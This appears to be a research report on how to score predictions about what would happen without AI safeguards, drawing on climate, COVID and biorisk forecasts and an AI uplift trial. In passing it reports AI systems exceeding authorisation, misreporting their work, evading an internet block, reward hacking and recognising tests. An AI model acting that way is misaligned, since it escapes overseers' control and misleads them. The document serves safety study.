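Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so the result is roughly the warming that a doubling would cause. A modeller who overestimated emissions but understood how the climate responds to them would do badly on the comparison over time but well on this one.

James Hansen's 1988 projections, which featured in testimony to the US Congress, show how much this matters. He and his colleagues published three scenarios. In the table, a skill score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than predicting no change.

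| Scenario | Forcing compared with reality | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high emissions | Grew 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B: the "most plausible" | Grew 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C: drastic cuts | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated warming by about 54%, but its forcing was also about 27% too high. Correcting for the excess forcing (1.54 / 1.27) leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the margin of error. The scenario with drastic cuts scored best on warming over time, although those cuts did not happen.

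Before the adjustment, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, and afterwards 14 were. Five projections became consistent and one became inconsistent, so the adjustment did not simply excuse bad forecasts. The one that became inconsistent, from 1970, had the right warming over time only because its forcing was too low and its climate too sensitive, and these errors cancelled. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures.

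Hausfather and colleagues used their ratio as a shortcut instead of the more direct approach, which is to put the actual emissions into the original model and see what temperature it gives. The shortcut works if warming is roughly proportional to forcing. It works badly for Scenario C, because the climate keeps responding to earlier emissions after forcing levels off. This is a serious limitation for counterfactual predictions, since the world without a mitigation may be very different from the one that occurred.

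*Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, from the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses the same two comparisons. Critics still cite the 1988 projections as too warm, and they are right about Scenario B's temperatures. Anyone who had used that scenario to plan sea defences would have cared about the whole error. The adjusted score is useful for a separate question, which is whether to trust the model when it has better inputs.

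### Scoring only the weeks when the assumptions held

Another approach is to ignore a forecast if its assumptions fail. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked several teams to project the epidemic months ahead under four scenarios at a time. One round might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored the 14 rounds that the Hub released.

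The researchers discarded every week after an unforeseen variant first caused at least half of infections, which happened on average 22 weeks into a projection. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants. This left only 31% of the projected weeks, counting each scenario separately.

In those weeks, the Hub's combined projection had 46% less error for cases and 58% less for deaths than assuming each would stay at its current level. Its 95% ranges contained the actual value about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. It identified only 24% of increases.

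Correct assumptions did not guarantee a good forecast. The Hub was roughly right about how easily the Delta variant would spread, but badly misjudged the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues think the likely reasons include vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and changes in people's behaviour. They also found that the scenarios they had kept scored better than the ones they had rejected or cut short in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some of the Hub's successes were probably luck.

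A forecaster who publishes four scenarios and is scored on the closest one also has an advantage, because they get several attempts, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest re-running the models with the conditions that actually occurred, which would avoid having to choose a scenario.

Their evaluation doesn't test the claims that matter most for assigning credit. Three rounds included different assumptions about precautions such as distancing, but the researchers lacked the data to check those assumptions. They also didn't score the difference between scenarios with and without a measure. One round, for example, compared an epidemic in which children could be vaccinated with one in which they could not. At most one of those could happen, so even a perfect score for it would not confirm the estimated benefit of vaccination.

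The Hub never released one other round of projections, because the Omicron variant made its assumptions obsolete before publication. This made sense for public health advice, but an AI registry should keep such entries, because otherwise its forecasters could withdraw predictions that were about to fail.

### Features that made scoring possible

Publishing a pair of scenarios makes the claimed benefit explicit. But the Ebola and COVID-19 pairs did not include a scenario in which people protected themselves without official action. The equivalent for AI is a forecast of what users, customers and rival companies would do if a developer left out a safeguard.

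Published code lets other people repeat the calculation. CDC released its Ebola model as a spreadsheet, so anyone could change the share of isolated patients and see the result. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes software that infectious disease modellers now share for collecting and scoring projections in a standard format. An AI developer would have to preserve the tested version of its model as well as the code. The Florence team found its mistake while refining its simulations, and a developer that had deleted the old model could not revisit its predictions in the same way.

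Intermediate quantities, such as infections per patient or warming per unit of forcing, let judges test part of the reasoning behind a prediction even when the final outcome never occurs. They are most useful if someone measures them independently. CDC's estimate of how many patients were isolated was not independent, because it came from the same case counts it was supposed to explain.

Finally, forecasters need a rule for which inputs judges may replace with observed values. Hausfather and colleagues and Howerton and colleagues chose their rules after the outcomes were known, so readers may suspect bias even if the rules were good. The AI developer in the invented example could register its rule in advance. The rule might let reviewers replace the expected 40 serious attempts with the number they find, but require them to keep the 0.5% chance that each attempt succeeds without the classifier,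 because that is the claim being tested.

This rule would understate the risk if the classifier had deterred some attackers. If deterrence had cut the number of attempts from 40 to 20, the formula would give a 10% risk of an outage without the classifier instead of 18%. Reviewers should therefore correct for any effect of the safeguard on the inputs they replace.

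## What predictions and tests of this kind exist for AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) is the closest AI equivalent to CDC's pair of Ebola scenarios. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong general forecasting records, for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants also estimated how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs) gained particular abilities, and if companies and governments took steps against misuse.

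| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are predictions without and with mitigation. Based on these medians, AI would add 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the measures would remove 0.85 points of that increase.

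The 0.4% figure is conditional on all the measures being in place together. AI companies would have to keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Because the measures are combined, AI companies and DNA sellers could each claim credit for most of the benefit if no epidemic occurs. A year without an epidemic would also hardly help distinguish 0.4% from 1.25%. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released models with open weights, so actual conditions in 2028 may match neither row.

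The forecasts of AI's abilities were much easier to score, and they were inaccurate. Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to beat the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a top team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained a second ability on its list, answering long questions about biological threats.

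The 1.5% risk that now applies, if the table is read literally, is a conditional forecast. Anyone told to assume that AI would match top virologists by early 2026 would also infer that AI was advancing faster than expected in other ways, so the rise from 0.3% reflects more than the effect of that ability.

### An estimate that a trial could check

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti expects this chance to rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI passes two thresholds, "absent further mitigations".

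To meet the thresholds, AI would have to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points in a randomised trial, from roughly 1% to 11%. An expert panel would also have to judge that AI helps people write satisfactory plans for an attack.

Righetti then multiplies a chain of estimates:

1. The number of people who could make such a virus without being stopped rises from about 89,000 to 981,000.
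2. A tiny share of them try in any one year, about 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates at baseline and 0.06 per million with AI.
3. An attack has about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic.
4. An epidemic kills about 2.5 million people.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, so the two ranges overlap. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% without the abilities and 0.6% with them. They made their estimates while reviewing Righetti's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had worked independently.

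A trial can test the first step fairly directly. The second is much harder to check because hardly anyone has tried such an attack. Like the 0.5% chance of success in the invented developer's entry, the chance of success at this second step largely determines the final figure, and testing the model will not reveal it.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial similar to the one Righetti describes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus. Three core tasks counted towards the main result: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes.

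Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use it with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers preregistered the trial and its main outcome, and judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

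Five people (6.6%) in the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with four (5.2%) in the AI group. AI users did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference just missed statistical significance. More of them also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

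The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. Ten successes against five would have meant that AI doubled the rate, but even that would not have reached significance. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies of this kind should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would worry anyone, and should test whether any effect is small enough to ignore instead of reporting "no significant difference". They measure the effect as a ratio:

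*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

For the main result, *U* was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling, but a fivefold effect, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of one worth worrying about, is well outside it. *U* becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that AI has made something newly possible, but in a small trial a single lucky success could trigger the warning.

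Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts of the share who would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
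| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Active Site's study is the closest AI research has come to scoring both halves of a counterfactual forecast. Active Site assigned access to AI at random, so reviewers could compare both forecasts, with AI and without it, against real results. However, the forecasts were about the effect of access to AI, not the effect of a safeguard.

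Superforecasters came closest on both figures. The virologists expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with the internet alone, perhaps because experts forget how hard a technique was to learn. But the groups were small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between them was statistically significant.

The ranking also depends on what gets scored. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The virologists were less accurate on each percentage but more accurate on the ratio between the two, which is what someone assessing AI's contribution cares about. A registry should therefore decide in advance whether to score the two forecasts separately, their difference, or their ratio.

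Active Site also wanted the forecasters to say beforehand how different results would change their view of the danger. Saying so in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. In the first survey, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain every change.

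In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, which o3 then did. Yet the estimate in a later survey was still 0.3%, even under a wider definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys drew on different groups of people, and some in the second may have assumed that AI companies' safeguards would work. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that people can reliably predict how they would react to a future capability.

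Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they expected it to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. Raising the laboratory forecast to correct for a general tendency to underestimate AI would have made it less accurate.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced. Forecasters who knew its result predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They also said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Someone could score the first two forecasts by running the trial again in those years.

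### Tests with the safeguards off

Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the models' safety classifiers switched off. This makes it a kind of pre-mitigation evaluation, which tests a model with some or all of its safeguards removed to find out what it could do for someone who got past them. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the model with the safeguards in place. The trial had no third group using the same models with the classifiers on, so it did not measure how much the classifiers reduced the help available.

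In 2025, few developers published evaluations of their models both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported tests of versions of Claude that refused few requests, Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Developers have released many models since then, so this describes past practice.

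Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards. As a substitute, they first asked four models chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to innocent questions | Dangerous requests it went along with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
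| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The top two rows are the most informative. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge but differed greatly in how often they agreed to misuse it, so knowledge alone would have been a poor guide to the risk. We can't use this comparison to measure the effect of a single safeguard, because the two models differ in many other ways.

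Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a more recent result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI stressed that its tests attacked no real systems.

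This is a reason to be more careful with GPT-6 Astra, but the comparison is between different models. To learn what a classifier prevents, testers would need to run the same model with and without it. The classifier might prevent few attacks like these, since a filter that looks for dangerous requests from users could miss an attack that no user requested.

Developers can make this comparison fairly easily because they can run the same test twice on a model, unlike on a patient. They send the model identical requests with one safeguard on and then off, keep everything else the same, and repeat the runs to average out the randomness in its answers. If the safeguard is a training method, they have to train two copies from the same starting point, which costs much more. Anthropic ran the cheaper kind of test in early 2025, sending thousands of machine-written jailbreaks to a Claude model with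 and without a new set of classifiers. The classifiers stopped the great majority of attacks that succeeded without them.

The result depends on which safeguards the testers remove. Testing a model with all of them removed would overstate the value of a single classifier, as the 70% does in the invented developer's example. Such a test is useful for estimating how bad things could get if someone stole the model and stripped out its protections.

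All of these experiments measure behaviour in a test, not how many people will try to misuse a model or how well real organisations defend themselves. The Active Site trial came closer to measuring harm because real people had to use the models' advice, and much of the ability the models showed on written tests did not carry over to laboratory work.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. OpenAI's safety report for a later version of Astra, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), says that this version showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, it would do little harm with or without a safeguard, so an experiment comparing the two conditions could make an essential safeguard look unnecessary.

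### What developers said when they held back

Developers have sometimes delayed a model or added protection because they feared what would happen otherwise. These decisions are natural times to predict the outcome without mitigation, since the developer has already thought about the danger.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text, but released only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others or generate abusive content in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI's list of possible misuses had no numbers or dates, so it can't be scored, and the lack of strong evidence was consistent with the delay being either sensible or pointless.

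OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 was a missed opportunity to test a counterfactual prediction. Unlike most safeguards, a delay ends, so a prediction about a full release can eventually be partly checked. In February 2019, OpenAI could have predicted how much misuse would follow if it released the full model immediately, and reviewers could have compared that with the misuse seen after the full release in November. The comparison would have been imperfect, because by then other people had built similar models and everyone had had nine months to prepare.

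As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and measures against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed this level of protection, but could not rule it out. That may be a good reason to act, but as a prediction it is almost impossible to get wrong, because it is compatible with both a 1% and a 90% chance that the protections were necessary.

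In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint also reports that in tests the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

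This is more concrete than the reasons given for GPT-2 because it describes behaviour that OpenAI had observed. But Jain's published remarks give no estimate of how often customers would have run into the problem or how much it would have harmed them. A sceptic can argue that users would have noticed that the assistant was unreliable and stopped using it, while a supporter can argue that the delay prevented serious damage.

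OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor communication about what the model had done was one of the faults that held back GPT-6.1, and a version of that fault seems to have reached customers.

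OpenAI could therefore estimate how much harm the delay prevented by running both models through the same tests and counting customer complaints about GPT-6.2. As an invented example, suppose GPT-6.2 misreported its work in 2% of test tasks, and its misreporting to customers led to 50 harmful mistakes. If GPT-6.1 misreported in 6% of test tasks, that would suggest about 150 such mistakes, assuming that harm rises in proportion to the test rate. Even with that assumption, the estimate would be better evidence than either side has now.

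Each decision could have come with a prediction that someone could later check.

| Decision | A prediction the developer could have registered (figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | If we release the full model today, outside researchers will document at least five large disinformation campaigns using it within six months |
| ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 | With the classifiers off, novices will complete at least three times as many steps of a safe laboratory exercise as novices with only the internet |
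| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | If 1,000 volunteer customers use the model for a month, it will exceed its authority in at least 1% of their tasks |

The second and third don't require anyone to release a dangerous model to the public, though the third would need willing customers and close supervision.

Another decision in the same period would have been easier to score. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and Bloomberg says it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI could have predicted how many agents would reach the internet in the next 100 runs under the old restrictions and under the new ones. Reviewers could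 soon have checked the second prediction against the actual count, and roughly checked the first against logs from before the pause.

### Grading developers on what they expect

A proposal from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, would give developers regular practice at making predictions that are later checked. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggests that before a model's release, a regulator should test whether the developer understands the model well enough to predict its behaviour. The developer submits the model and its test results. The regulator then designs new tests of the same general kind and describes them to the developer, but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares those predictions with the model's actual results.

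If the developer's predictions are little better than guesses, its assurances about how the model will behave in public deserve less trust. The regulator could ask for more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

A score of 70% is weak evidence on a short test, because someone who guesses has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 yes-or-no questions right. On 100 questions, it would be almost impossible to get that score by guessing. The regulator also has to allow for easy questions. If the model fails 18 of 20 tasks, a developer that answers "no" every time will score 90% without understanding the model. Chan's suggested comparison with an independent group, which knows only basic facts such as the model's size, would expose this because the group could also score 90% by always answering "no".

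Chan acknowledges that a developer unsure how its model will behave could run more tests instead of making predictions, and that grading individual developers would achieve little if nobody can predict these results well. A regulator will also worry most about developers that underestimate a model's abilities, but if it punishes only that error, developers will learn to overestimate. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind a prediction as well as its accuracy, and watching for developers that repeatedly guess too high.

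The proposal covers models in general, but a small change would extend it to the effects of safeguards. The regulator could ask the developer to predict the results of each new test twice, once with a named safeguard on and once with it off, and then run both versions. Both predictions could be scored within days, with no harm to anyone. A developer that had done well on 200 such pairs would deserve more trust when it predicted something that nobody could test, although skill at predicting test results might not extend to predicting what attackers will do.

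Abaluck's sample forecast is a precise example of the harder kind of prediction. The quantity to predict is the probability that, if OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029. The incident counts only if access to GPT-7 was a substantial cause. The safeguards listed in the forecast are training to refuse dangerous requests, identity checks for customers with high-risk biology questions, and different levels of access for different users.

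It is still a conditional forecast, so a low probability could just mean that OpenAI would omit the safeguards only when that was safe. Abaluck accepts that counterfactual forecasts would in principle be more useful for decisions, but he prefers conditional ones as a warning that some action is needed, because a counterfactual forecast depends heavily on the details of the action. Assigning credit afterwards requires those details.

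Some predictions would be dangerous to publish in full, because a detailed forecast of how novices would misuse a model could help them do it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes run a secure register for experiments on harmful uses of AI, with restricted access and an independent review of each plan before researchers collect any data. The same register could hold no-mitigation predictions. The institute would publish each entry's date and, later, its score, but keep the dangerous parts private.

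The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, might provide a channel for such predictions. It asks the developers that sign it to assess their models' most serious risks and report the results to the EU's AI Office. These assessments need not contain scoreable predictions, since a developer can call a risk "acceptable" without saying what it expects to happen. But the AI Office could ask each developer to add a few dated forecasts of what would happen with and without its main safeguards, and to specify the test results that would prove the forecasts wrong. As an outside body, the AI Office could preserve the original versions, which is most of what preregistration requires.

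## How much credit can an uneventful outcome earn?

Suppose a developer has registered its forecasts, the forecast period has ended, and the harm has not occurred. How much this should change anyone's opinion depends on how probable each explanation made that outcome. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the chance of an observation if one explanation is true divided by its chance if another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* uses this ratio to measure how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither explanation.

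The ratio changes the odds by multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If someone thinks two explanations are equally likely and then sees evidence that is three times as probable under one of them, the odds favoring that explanation become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

### Rare harms

In the expert study described in the previous section, the median annual risk of a human-caused epidemic was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives both figures. Suppose AI gains that ability and the safeguards are in place. If they work as well as the experts expected, the chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.6%. If they do nothing, it is 98.75%. The likelihood ratio is

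0.996 ÷ 0.9875 ≈ 1.009

One quiet year is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards work. The ratios for separate years multiply, but reaching a ratio of 10 would still take about 270 quiet years. Even if the safeguards worked exactly as expected, the chance of going that long without an epidemic would be only 34%.

Telling working safeguards from a danger that never existed is harder still. A sceptic who thinks AI adds nothing to the risk might stay at the experts' baseline of 0.3%. Distinguishing 0.3% from 0.4% with a likelihood ratio of 10 would take about 2,300 quiet years. A single epidemic would be much more informative. It is about three times as probable at a 1.25% risk as at 0.4%, so it would cancel the evidence from roughly 130 quiet years. But the absence of a catastrophe is not enough on its own to score forecasts like these.

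Engineers have the same problem with software that must almost never fail, such as flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion about how often a program fails. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

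After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%, and of another 10,000 at only about 9%. To have even odds of another billion failure-free hours, they would first have to watch for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without seeing a failure. Anyone who claims such reliability after a short test is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand.

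By the same formula, after ten uneventful years with advanced AI, someone with no other evidence would be justified in giving only even odds that the next ten will also be uneventful. Those odds are generous, because the formula assumes the program stays the same, and developers keep replacing their models.

### Adding a registered indicator

A developer can earn much more credit with a prediction that an experiment can check. Suppose it registers a prediction that a dangerous behaviour, such as deleting files without permission, will appear in a model trained without a new safety method but not in a copy trained with it. Both parts of the prediction come true, and the outcome is uneventful. The figures below are invented.

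| | Alignment was easy | It was hard and the work was effective | It was hard, the work was ineffective, and the world was lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a quiet outcome | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability after a quiet outcome | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Chance that the behaviour appears without the method | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that it then vanishes with the method | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
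| Probability after all three results | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The bottom row is the starting probability in each column multiplied by that column's three chances. For effective work, this gives 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.171. The other columns give about 0.025 and 0.024, so effective work accounts for 0.171 of a total of 0.220, or 78%.

The uneventful outcome raised the probability that the safety researchers' work was effective only from 25% to 27%, and the probability that alignment was easy from 50% to 56%. Almost all the evidence for crediting the researchers comes from the experiment.

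The starting probabilities are a matter of opinion. A sceptic who gave easy alignment a 90% starting probability, and split the rest equally between effective and ineffective work, would end with a 41% probability that the work was effective, instead of 78%. Judges should therefore publish the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. In this example, the experiment's result is 14.4 times as probable if the work was effective as if alignment was easy (0.72 ÷ 0.05), and 4.5 times as probable as if the work was ineffective (0.72 ÷ 0.16).

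Multiplying the chances assumes that, under each explanation, the result of the experiment does not change the chance of a quiet outcome. This independence assumption becomes more important when a developer registers several indicators. Two independent experiments, each with a ratio of 14.4, would together give a ratio of about 207. If the second only repeats the first in different words, the combined ratio is still 14.4, and a judge who multiplied the two would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

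The answer also depends heavily on the 0.1, the chance that the behaviour appears even though alignment was easy. Raising only that figure to 0.5 cuts the probability of effective work from 78% to 54%. A sceptic might go further and argue that an AI model will naturally misbehave when developers leave out part of its training, and that "easy" means ordinary training fixes the problem. If the sceptic expects the behaviour to appear and vanish as often as the safety researchers do, the experiment cannot help decide between effective work and easy alignment. Their probabilities would then be 31% and 65%.

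Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, reports that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and that adjusting the training partly fixed it. A safety researcher could count this as a danger found and reduced, while a sceptic could call it debugging. Such a result would be useful evidence only if both had registered beforehand how likely they thought it was.

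### Results that favour the sceptic

The same experiment can count against safety work. With the figures in the table, and given a quiet outcome, there are three possible results.

| Result | Chance of this result | Easy | Effective work | Ineffective work and luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour never appears, even without the method | 59% | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| It appears without the method and vanishes with it | 25% | 11% | 78% | 11% |
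| It appears without the method and remains with it | 16% | 18% | 14% | 69% |

If the behaviour never appears, the probability of effective work falls from 27% to 9%. The three possible values, weighted by their chances, still average 27%. Researchers who report their beliefs honestly cannot expect an experiment to raise their credit on average, so they should be suspicious of one that could only raise it.

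In the Active Site laboratory trial, AI helped novices less than forecasters had expected. Safeguards probably don't explain this, since the researchers had removed them from some of the models. Parry and colleagues found that, among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.18% to 0.10% once they knew the result. The odds fell by a factor of about 1.8, which is modest but far more than a quiet year could justify.

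Some safety researchers have also lowered their estimates because a problem they feared did not appear. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing alignment methods, described three threats, including that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could produce a misaligned model on its own. He gave this threat a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowers his estimate to 1–5% because models have grown a great deal without showing the problem. Using the midpoint of each range, the change implies that he treated this evidence as about 2.6 times as probable under safe pretraining as under catastrophic pretraining.

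Hubinger had never expected most of the danger to come from pretraining, so this changed his overall view little. He had estimated a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from a different threat, that training AI to pursue goals over long periods, for example by running a business, would teach it to seek power and hide its aims. He thinks this threat has hardly been tested, because developers had done little such training when he wrote. This reply is fair if it comes with a prediction of what will happen when they do more.

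Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If we take the middle of each range, his odds fell by a factor of about 12. A few uneventful years could not justify so large a change, but evidence about models' behaviour might, and Dalrymple does think current models are better aligned than he expected. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replies that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

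Someone whose predicted behaviour fails to appear can always say that it will appear in the next model. This may be true, but the new prediction should go into a new entry, and the failed one should still count. With the figures in the example, each failure is 4.5 times as probable if alignment is easy, so three independent failures in a row would be about 91 times as probable.

### From tests to harm in the world

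Whether a model deletes practice files in a test may not predict whether it harms customers. An author can reduce this problem by registering how they expect the indicator to relate to the harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to consider several possible results of a 2026 repeat of the Active Site trial. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded with AI, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in the success rate raised the estimated risk only about fourfold.

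The forecasters also thought the trial was more closely connected to novices' ability to construct a virus than to an outbreak. That is sensible, because an outbreak also needs someone who wants to cause one. A registry could use several indicators at different distances from the harm, such as written answers, laboratory work and real attempts at misuse.

The last link remains a matter of judgement. Nobody can check the 1.3% by waiting for outbreaks, as the calculation of quiet years shows. Better tests may not help much either. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot use tests in one setting to predict how reliable a program will be in another, because they have no measure of how demanding each setting is. They were writing about conventional software in 1993, but the problem is probably no easier for AI agents that work with strangers' files and money.

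### Models that recognise tests

Suppose that ineffective training only teaches the model to recognise tests and hide the behaviour during them, so the chance that the behaviour seems to vanish rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If both predictions come true, the probability that the work was effective falls from 78% to 56%, and the probability that the work was ineffective and the outcome was luck rises from 11% to 36%.

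Recognition also weakens results that favour the sceptic. A dangerous model that hides its behaviour even without the safety method might show it 20% of the time instead of 80%. Not seeing the behaviour would then raise the probability of easy alignment only from 56%, based on the quiet outcome alone, to 59%.

Developers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building tests from records of real work. They can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model is thinking about the test. Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at acting well in tests, but not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about doing so. Anthropic proposes combining about half a dozen methods, so that a dangerous model would have to get past all of them at once.

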